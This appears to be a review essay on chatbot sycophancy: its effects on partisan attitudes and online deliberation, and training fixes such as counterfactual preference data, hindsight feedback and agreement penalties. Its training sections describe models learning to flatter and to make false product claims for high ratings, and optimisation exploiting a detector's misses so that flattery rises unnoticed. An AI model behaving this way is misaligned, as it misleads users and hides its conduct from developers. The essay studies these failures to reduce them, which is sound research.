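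The chatbot without special instructions, which is closest to everyday use, had no effect on political attitudes, according to a summary of the work by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and state a position. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 play a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agree or disagree with that position, for up to four exchanges. Which version people talked to made no measurable difference to how extreme their positions became. The participants had picked issues that mattered to them, and such views may be hard to shift in a few minutes.

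Their feelings about the two parties did change. The table shows how they differed from people who talked with an agreeing member of their own party. The warmth gap is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other on a 100-point scale. It averaged 47.5 points at the start. The other two columns use five-point scales.

| Chatbot's role | Warmth gap | Satisfaction with the chat | Willingness to discuss politics again |
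|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The bottom row's effect on warmth disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. In the top row, the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party narrowed mainly because they felt cooler towards their own. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone. However, people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position.

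Kim and colleagues had no group that avoided politics. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment with such a group. For five minutes, 1,069 partisans talked with a chatbot that either played a typical political opponent or debated whether cats or dogs are better. Talking to the simulated opponent reduced partisan hostility.

Challenging people's views can also backfire. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that among 336 people who talked with chatbots arguing from political values, those with moderate views seemed easier to persuade, while those with more extreme views sometimes held more firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. This observation comes from reading the conversations, so further experiments are needed to test it.

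### Ordinary chatbots brought opposing sides closer

The best evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they had no chat, a chat of about three minutes with a model that imitated ordinary ChatGPT, or a chat with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

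The ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, compared with no chat. If people had taken these points at face value, the gap should have grown, as 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result expected.

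With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat (0.03 standard deviations smaller, which could be chance). The extra sycophancy therefore removed the benefit of the conversation but did not widen the gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that even slanted advice contains information, and that people who expect flattery discount it. A regular user may learn little when a chatbot praises a plan but a lot when it mentions a drawback. Two results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users, and the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

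People can discount flattery only if they notice it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement easily told highly sycophantic ones from less sycophantic ones (a difference of 2.3 standard deviations). But Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, support had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

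The type of question may also explain why these results look so different from Cheng and colleagues'. A chatbot can give an investor new information about savings accounts, but in a quarrel it has only one party's version and can add little except a verdict. This explanation remains a guess, however, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, and Cheng and colleagues' study had no no-chat group.

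### Do people want more agreement?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, because participants trusted the supportive chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. But participants stated this intention after one exchange, and the study compared the supportive chatbot with one that told people they were wrong. The results therefore do not show that people prefer support to balanced advice.

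Comparisons with milder chatbots suggest that people like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be due to chance. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that gave arguments on both sides scored 5.5 out of 7 for trust, compared with 5.2 for one that always agreed and 4.6 for one that always disagreed.

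In preference tuning, the reward for validation may therefore depend on which replies raters compare. A validating reply should easily beat a scolding one, but it might have no advantage over one that takes the user seriously and also mentions the other side.

### From a private chat to an argument with someone else

If the results of the experiments on conflict apply here, the resident whose chatbot only agreed with her about the bus may also be less willing to admit that she was rude in an earlier message to a councillor. The councillor may then reply rudely. Her private exchange with the chatbot could therefore worsen the discussion for people who never used it.

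Song and colleagues tested part of this chain, and their result suggests the opposite. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student first discussed the question for at least five rounds with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that always agreed, always disagreed or gave both sides. The student then discussed it by text with a person, in fact a research assistant following a script, who disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus.

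| Chatbot | Changed their stance after the chatbot | Turns agreeing with the person | Turns disagreeing with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% | 12% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% | 14% |

Students who had just talked with an agreeable chatbot were more agreeable to a human opponent. Song and colleagues suggest that they had picked up the chatbot's manner. This could make a discussion friendlier, but saying "you make a good point" is weak evidence that someone has considered the point. People reconsidered most often after talking with the chatbot that always disagreed. Students who had faced that chatbot also tended to praise their human opponent's reasoning, while the others more often mentioned friendliness.

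The experiment is small, and the analysis treats 502 turns from 83 people as independent, which makes the difference in agreement look more certain than it is. How often people changed their stance did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots. The results may not carry over to online arguments, because few people feel personally attacked over economic growth, and a scripted partner who seeks consensus is easier to agree with than most strangers online.

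None of these experiments tracked how participants behaved in a real forum. Nearly all the measurements came within minutes of a single session, and Kim and colleagues' follow-up suggests that such effects fade. Someone who consults a chatbot about every dispute might renew the effect each time or learn to discount the chatbot's support. Willingness to apologise to a partner also differs from willingness to concede a point about a transport budget. A better test would randomly assign regular users to a more or less validating chatbot for several weeks and record whether they conceded points or answered objections in their own online discussions.

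### When validation could help

People may listen better once they feel heard, and someone who doubts their own sound complaint may need encouragement to raise it. Kim and colleagues provide some support for the value of agreement. People who talked to a chatbot playing an agreeing member of the other party felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party than people who heard agreement from their own side. Agreement helped here because people didn't expect it from the other party, and a general-purpose assistant with no party can't easily reproduce that effect.

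The evidence that validation makes criticism easier to take is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this effect, but flattery did not seem to help people accept information that went against their leaning.

Still, warmth by itself did little harm in these experiments. A chatbot could therefore probably acknowledge that losing the bus is hard on the resident's mother and explain why the council cut it, without making the resident more certain of her case.

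## Experiments on group discussion: does deliberation get worse?

Suppose the complaint about the number 14 bus draws forty replies, and half the neighbours write theirs with AI help. The discussion could get worse in several ways. People might give fewer reasons, or stop answering the arguments against their view. The forty replies might contain only a few independent judgements. Neighbours might trust one another less and stop reading closely. Any of these can happen without the others, so a study that measures only one can't show whether deliberation has declined.

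To score reasons and responses to opposing arguments, researchers often use the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, adapted it to online chat. Their version scores each message on seven dimensions:

- engagement with the conversation
- level of justification (how fully the writer supports a claim with reasons)
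- content of justification (whose interests the reasons appeal to)
- respect for groups
- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- effort to build consensus, for instance by proposing a compromise

A message like "I'm against it" gets a low score. In one of the better messages, a participant conceded that facial recognition has advantages, objected that live scanning of public places is "too wide a dragnet", and proposed searches backed by warrants instead.

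The index scores messages one at a time, so it can't detect a loss of independence. If ten neighbours pasted the same well-argued paragraph, all ten copies would score highly.

Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for such measures. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. Less disagreement isn't necessarily an improvement either, because some visible dissent is normal in a group that is working well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 advisers who answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet in about 61% of cases each side has at least two advisers.

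### The argument from lost independence

A group can judge better than its members because their errors partly cancel. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and decide independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five copy one adviser who is right 70% of the time, they are all wrong together 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% when they decide independently. Their unanimity looks just as convincing when they are wrong as when they are right.

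Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose n people estimate a number, such as the cost of restoring the bus. Each person's error has the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

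m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.1, m is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9. Adding more people hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

AI would cause such a loss only if models share errors, people adopt those errors, and the harm from the extra correlation outweighs any gain in individual accuracy.

There is good evidence that models share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so asking a second chatbot offers little protection against error.

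It is less clear how much worse this is than the correlation among people. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The models' errors also partly reflect chance. If two forecasters independently conclude that an event is 70% likely and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7. The human range also implies that crowds had correlated errors before anyone used AI. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are only about as useful as three independent ones.

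Spiro then looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts later moved towards what the models would predict, but mostly because they were moving towards the truth. Beyond that, a gap of 10 percentage points between crowd and models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect this small, and it measured the later forecasts from February 2023, only a few months after the release. The crowd was also much more accurate than these models, so its members had little reason to copy them.

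People without such expertise may be easier to mislead. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions but were right less often. Everyday AI advice is usually more accurate, but a similar effect in a public discussion would lead people who might have stayed silent to repeat the same mistake with confidence.

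Better individual judgement could make up for lost independence, but in a large group the gain has to be big. If AI raised the correlation between 100 people's errors from 0.1 to 0.2, the variance of their average would nearly double, and each person's error variance would have to fall by about half to offset this. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants moved closer together after talking with an ordinary chatbot, and that their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Convergence therefore isn't always a sign of harm, but a gain for individuals doesn't show what happens to the average of a large crowd.

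Ordinary discussion also makes judgements less independent, often for good reason. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) summarises research in which the average of estimates agreed on by small groups was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's independent estimates. Other research found that social influence led to herding. The difference may depend on whether people converge by comparing reasons or by copying an answer.

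### Similar wording and correlated judgement

Similar wording in AI-assisted writing is weak evidence that people's judgements have become correlated. Two neighbours who disagree about restoring the bus service could ask the same chatbot to write their comments and post texts with the same structure and stock phrases. Two others could repeat the same wrong cost figure from a chatbot in their own words, and a search for shared phrasing would miss the shared error.

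Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, compared how readers judged people's own writing and AI-assisted writing from the same people. They asked 1,501 people in Britain to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own text, and the person could edit the result. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged both versions without knowing how each was written.

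AI assistance made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on scales from 0 to 100. Writers whose own text seemed unusually unsure gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. AI assistance also made readers' impressions of different writers more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics in the study.

This matters for deliberation because expressions of doubt help a group weigh people's claims. A neighbour who vaguely remembers that the bus ran half empty should sound less certain than the driver who counted the passengers. If AI makes both sound sure, the group can no longer tell whose claim deserves more weight, even though neither has changed their mind. Writers did little to prevent this, editing only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferring the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

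An assistant can also change what people think as they write. Song and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people whose writing assistant suggested text favouring one side became more likely to take that side. If many people used an assistant with the same slant, their wording would be similar and their judgements would be correlated.

### Four AI tools in groups of five

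In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested AI writing tools in live discussions. In January 2025, they put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site resembling Reddit. Each group had three ten-minute text discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In the others, every member could use one of four tools based on GPT-4o.

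| Tool | What it offered | Members who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | An assistant in a side window | 94.4% |
| Conversation starters | Ideas for how to begin a reply | 71.7% |
| Feedback | Comments on a draft before posting | 74.8% |
| Suggestions | Three ready-made replies: agreeing, neutral and disagreeing | 64.3% |

In the chat and suggestion tools, GPT-4o had instructions to be "highly engaging" and to encourage people to like and comment. The tools therefore had an engagement objective, but it came from a prompt rather than from training.

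All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words with the chat assistant, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. People who had the chat or suggestion tool became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly within groups. Comments written with that tool had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply than other comments in the same groups, after adjusting for topic, timing and a few other factors.

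However, none of the four tools improved readers' overall experience, and all of them increased the share of "dislike" reactions. People in groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters found the other members' comments less informative and lower in quality.

Participants also rated how much the replies to their own comments had added to the discussion. Møller and colleagues report lower ratings with every tool except suggestions, but their regression with demographic controls gives weaker support for this. On a five-point scale, ratings were 0.29 points lower with conversation starters, 0.18 lower with chat, 0.09 lower with feedback and 0.07 higher with suggestions. Only the drop for conversation starters was statistically significant. That result may also be less certain than it looks, because the regression appears to treat participants as independent even though five of them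 judged the same conversation.

Conversation starters were therefore the tool most clearly linked to more replies, but the groups that had them also rated replies lowest. A platform that compared the tools only by number of replies would have chosen conversation starters.

People using the suggestion tool agreed more often than they disagreed. Of the 1,197 suggestions they selected, 48.6% agreed with the comment they were answering, 30.0% were neutral and 21.4% disagreed. Because the tool offered one suggestion of each kind, this imbalance came from people's choices rather than from a sycophantic model. The agreeing share was higher in discussions of basic income (51.3%) than of cats and dogs (43.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Møller and colleagues don't report how often people agreed in the groups without AI, so the tool may not have made anyone more agreeable. Suggestions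 drew more "love" reactions than comments in the control groups did. The tool's relatively good ratings could reflect enjoyment of agreement as much as the quality of the replies, but the study did not test this.

The researchers did not count reasons or answers to objections. Results from the feedback tool are slight evidence that AI can help with both. When people revised a comment about basic income after getting feedback, they most often changed the argument (17.3%).

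### Did AI spoil the human comments that followed?

Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI lowers the quality of later conversation in a thread, even among people who don't use it. If so, a few AI users could affect everyone in the thread. This could happen because a generic comment gives the next person little to answer, so their reply is generic too.

The evidence for this spill-over, the lower ratings for replies and the extra dislikes, is indirect because everyone in these groups had access to the tool. A poorly rated reply may itself have come from AI. The researchers don't report a comparison of unassisted comments that followed AI text with those that did not.

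The raters may also have become harsher. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* reports two experiments in which people interacted with either an AI or a person, then rated a caption by someone else. Those who had interacted with the AI gave ratings about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is also a spill-over, but it affects people's judgment of human work rather than the quality of that work.

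*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* reports that conversations between 291 pairs discussing a policy issue had more negative emotional content when the app offered negative ready-made replies than when it offered positive ones. The analysis included the ready-made replies, so some of the difference came directly from the AI text. Researchers could isolate the effect on people by giving the tool to one member of each five-person group and having outsiders rate what the other four write.

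### When readers suspect AI

Participants in Møller and colleagues' control groups, which had no AI tool and were barred from using outside ones, still suspected 13.8% of the other members of using AI. In groups with a tool, participants suspected 38–44%. Part of the harm to discussion could come from this suspicion rather than from the text itself.

When readers aren't thinking about AI, its involvement seems to do little damage to trust. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and AI-refined versions of them. On average, readers trusted both kinds about equally. When the researchers later asked which posts AI had altered, readers were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. Röttger and colleagues' readers, who also didn't know which texts involved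 AI, trusted AI-assisted writers more.

Trust usually falls once people think AI is involved. Joos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less if a label claimed they had used an AI writing assistant, even though the hosts had written the profiles themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It adds that this drop in trust appears where people believe that human and AI text are mixed, which researchers call the Replicant Effect. However, Joos and colleagues also cite a larger study in which AI labels had no significant effect on credibility.

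If readers distrust text that seems artificial but can't reliably tell whether it is, they will distrust some people who wrote every word themselves. A neighbour who sincerely writes "Thank you for raising this" may look like a bot. People interviewed for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help in online mental health support, feared that members would begin to doubt every comment if they knew such a tool existed. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

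Reassurance may help. *Are you an AI?* (2026) reports that when crisis counsellors acknowledged clients' suspicions and reassured them, outcomes were much better than when counsellors avoided the subject. The comparison is observational, so clients who were easier to help may also have been easier to reassure. Someone reading forty replies in a neighbourhood group is also unlikely to ask each writer whether they are an AI.

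More trust is not always good for a discussion. In Joos and colleagues' experiment, readers' trust rose most when the model was instructed to add an idea that wasn't in the original post, even though the post's author hadn't checked the addition.

### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

The strongest evidence that AI can improve deliberation comes from Li and colleagues, who measured how people argued with one another afterwards. In their study, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition, with one topic per group.

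Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent would reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral, keep replies to two or three sentences and avoid conversational filler.

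Groups that prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than groups that watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that reflected in writing. Written reflection alone produced no detectable improvement, so time to think does not explain the result.

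The improvement seemed to come from fuller justifications, more respect for counterarguments and more effort to reach consensus, though none of these measures on its own differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from the video groups. The improvement appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38 standard deviations) but not in groups where nobody held an opposing view. Many of the groups without opposing views discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may also have contributed to this difference.

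The chatbot did not seem to steer people. Total opinion change was about the same in all three conditions, but among people who had used the chatbot, more of it occurred before the discussion. During the discussion, the distance between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups and by 0.37 in the video groups. This convergence made members' opinions less statistically independent, but it came after they had exchanged reasons.

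The same model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have scored participants too generously if they picked up some of its phrasing. Its scores agreed well with another model's and, for 108 messages, with human judgements. Every member of a group had prepared in the same way, so the study did not test whether one well-prepared person improves a discussion among people who haven't prepared.

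This chatbot sometimes asked probing questions that helped people examine their own case before they met an opponent. These questions may look like solicitation, but they differ from "What would you want the council to hear first?", which mainly invites another comment.

Disagreement can have a similar use. In Song and colleagues' study, students changed their stance most often after talking with the chatbot that always disagreed. The paper also cites research in which AI systems playing devil's advocate amplified minority voices in group decisions. But the students trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, so a company that chose chatbots by user ratings would probably reject it.

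### Mediators that draft a common statement

The Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement that people with different views might all accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which each member of a small group first writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then writes many candidate statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as an election would and shows the group the winning statements. Members vote on these and write critiques, which the system uses to produce a revised set. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

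The rule the system uses to combine rankings can affect whether a compromise wins. Suppose two of five neighbours want the number 14 bus restored and two want the money spent elsewhere. The fifth wants a bus on clinic days only, which is everyone else's second choice. The clinic-day bus would come last if each person voted only for their first choice. But it beats each alternative by three to two in a direct comparison, so it wins under the Schulze method, one of the ranked-voting rules the system can use.

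In the original experiments, published in 2024, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more. The researchers replicated these findings with a demographically representative British sample.

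These results complicate the case against preference tuning, because the researchers trained the reward model on participants' rankings. The machine is therefore optimised for approval, much as a chatbot is, but the approval must come from people who disagree with each other. A statement that flatters one side would rank badly with the other.

However, members of these groups wrote to the mediator, not to one another. Their endorsement shows that the machine can produce wording people accept, which may be useful when a council needs a recommendation. The endorsement is weaker evidence that people answered each other's arguments.

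### What separates helpful from harmful uses

Møller and colleagues' findings fit poorly with the obvious explanation for these mixed results, that AI helps when it prompts people to think and does harm when it writes for them. Their suggestion tool, which supplied complete replies, had the best reply ratings of the four tools, while conversation starters, which only proposed an approach, had the worst.

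The goal given to the AI may matter more. Møller and colleagues told two of their tools to be engaging, while Li and colleagues told their chatbot to be neutral and the Habermas Machine looked for common ground. Engagement and quality also diverged in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments on simulated social media, AI summaries of a thread improved the quality of people's comments but reduced engagement with the conversation. The summaries also pulled the comments towards their own content, so the comments may have become less independent as they improved.

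Differences in measurement could explain some of the contrast. Møller and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the comments, Li and colleagues had a model score the arguments, and the main test of the Habermas Machine was endorsement. The longer comments in Møller and colleagues' groups might have scored well on the Discourse Quality Index, and participants might have found Li and colleagues' better-argued discussions tedious. On Change.org, raters preferred petitions written with access to AI, but the public supported them no more than petitions written without it. Applying all of these measures to the same discussions would show whether the findings conflict.

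None of these experiments varies only preference tuning. They use finished models and change the instructions or the tool, so they can show how an AI system affects a discussion but not which stage of training is responsible. In the closest test, researchers removed parts of the Habermas Machine and found that the simulated election, which includes the reward model, contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. But that reward model judges statements for a group, and the test did not measure how people argued.

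To test the effect of preference tuning directly, researchers could give every group the same writing tool and instructions, but randomly assign each group a version of the same model from before or after tuning. They could record each person's judgement privately before and after the discussion, then measure the reasons people gave, their answers to objections and their trust. Suitable versions already exist for open models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

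## Changes to training that could counter the style

Developers who want a chatbot to flatter less can change the comparisons it learns from, the reward model, the optimisation, the written rules for its behaviour, or the metrics they use to decide what to launch. The right choice depends on where the flattery comes from. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested, validation of users rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began, so cleaner comparisons alone might leave much of it in place. But some of the base models' replies in that test were malformed, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

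### Counterexamples in the preference data

If a reward model has learned to score a feature highly for its own sake, developers can train it on examples in which the reply with that feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation. They selected pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature from the comparisons used to train their four reward models. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected replies and put the new pairs into the training data, with the original preferred replies still marked as better.

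For a question about the health benefits of exercise, such a pair might look like this (a constructed example):

| Label | Reply |
|---|---|
| Preferred | Exercise strengthens the heart and lowers blood pressure. |
| Rejected, with flattery added | You're absolutely right to ask about exercise! Studies have found that it is good for you. |

GPT-4o added flattery to the rejected reply, which was already the worse of the two, so the label could reflect either the flattery or the lower quality. Pairing a reply with the same reply with flattery added would make flattery the only possible explanation for the label.

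The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the reply with more of the feature (the skew difference) fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

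Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, since the reward models had chosen flattering replies slightly less often than people did even before the extra training. The human majority on the flattery pairs was close to a coin toss, so the rise is weak evidence that the reward models got worse. A developer who wanted less flattery regardless of raters' preferences might count the result as a success.

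### Different raters and later ratings

Developers can also change how they combine ratings. A single reward model averages over its raters, so a large group's taste can outweigh a smaller one's. Suppose 70% of raters score a gushing reply 0.9 and the other 30% score it 0.2, while everyone scores a plain reply 0.6. The gushing reply wins on average, 0.69 to 0.60. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes training a separate reward model for each group and maximising the score of the least satisfied one. The plain reply then wins because its lowest group score is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the gushing reply. According to the paper, this method needs stable, coherent groups, which real users may not form.

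*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train a reward model for a minority group. Developers first score the group's comparisons with a general reward model, then keep only the pairs on which the group and the model disagree, because those pairs contain the information that the general model lacks.

Community Alignment's varied raters favoured agreement much less than those in Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. This is the closest thing to measured evidence that a wider mix of raters reduces validation, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the mix. A wider mix also can't remove a preference for affirmation that every group shares.

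Stronger evidence supports changing when people rate conversations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so a false promise can earn a high rating. With hindsight feedback, the shopper rates it after learning whether the chosen product met their requirement. One shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

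Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the shoppers and simulate what happened next, because waiting for real purchases would be slow. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

They then tested two finished chatbots, both versions of Llama 3 8B, on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
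|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row shows why ordinary ratings miss the problem. People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

The effect on sycophancy was small. On a separate benchmark, where lower is better, the model scored 68.5% before this training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Shopping also suits the method unusually well because the product either has the feature or it doesn't. If the resident asks a chatbot how to save the number 14 bus, the outcome may take months and will depend mostly on the council, so a simulator would have to guess it. In a quarrel, a later rating from the user alone would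 still leave out the other person's view.

### A penalty on agreement

If biased comparisons have already produced a biased reward model, a developer can correct the score instead. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that applies when a prompt contains a false belief:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ · A(y)

Here A(y) is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

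λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and β is the optimisation pressure. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, m₁ is smaller than m₀ and the penalty is zero.

In the muscle example from the formal analysis, agreeing replies scored 0.49 higher than corrections, so a penalty of λ = 0.49 cancels the gap at any β and keeps agreement at its original 40%. Without the penalty, training at β = 4 would have raised agreement to 83%.

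Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction stops optimisation from making the model more sycophantic than it started. They also prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply, so training can still favour the clear and well-informed ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the 40% that was there before optimisation, which matters if a model picks up most of its sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning.

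Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer would probably use one value for all of them. The guarantee would then hold only on average, so agreement could still rise on some questions if it fell on others.

The proof also assumes that the developer can tell which beliefs are false and which replies endorse them. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply a view without stating it, that neutral replies can be hard to distinguish from soft endorsements, and that optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

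Suppose the detector recognises nine out of ten agreeing replies in the muscle example and misses the tenth, which agrees in some less obvious way. At the start, 36% of all replies are recognised agreement, 4% are missed agreement and 60% are corrections. With a penalty of 0.49 and β = 4, missed agreement grows from 4% to 23%, and total agreement rises from 40% to 52%. But the agreement that the detector recognises falls from 36% to 29%, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the fix had worked.

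Suppressing flattery during training could produce a new formula. A detector trained to catch "You're absolutely right" might miss "That question gets at something most people overlook", and training would then favour the second phrase until it became as familiar as the first.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem "reward bias substitution". Correcting one bias moves the optimisation pressure onto another feature that the reward model also scores highly. To demonstrate this with length, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against an open reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in the reply. They did four training runs with no penalty and four with each of two penalty sizes.

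| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate, and the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. The same training without the length penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy.

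If training removes expressions of doubt, such as "I may be wrong about this", one likely reason is that they add words and are easy to cut. Reward models also tend to favour a confident tone. Losing these expressions for the sake of brevity would be bad for public discussion, since readers already find AI-assisted writers more confident than the same people writing alone.

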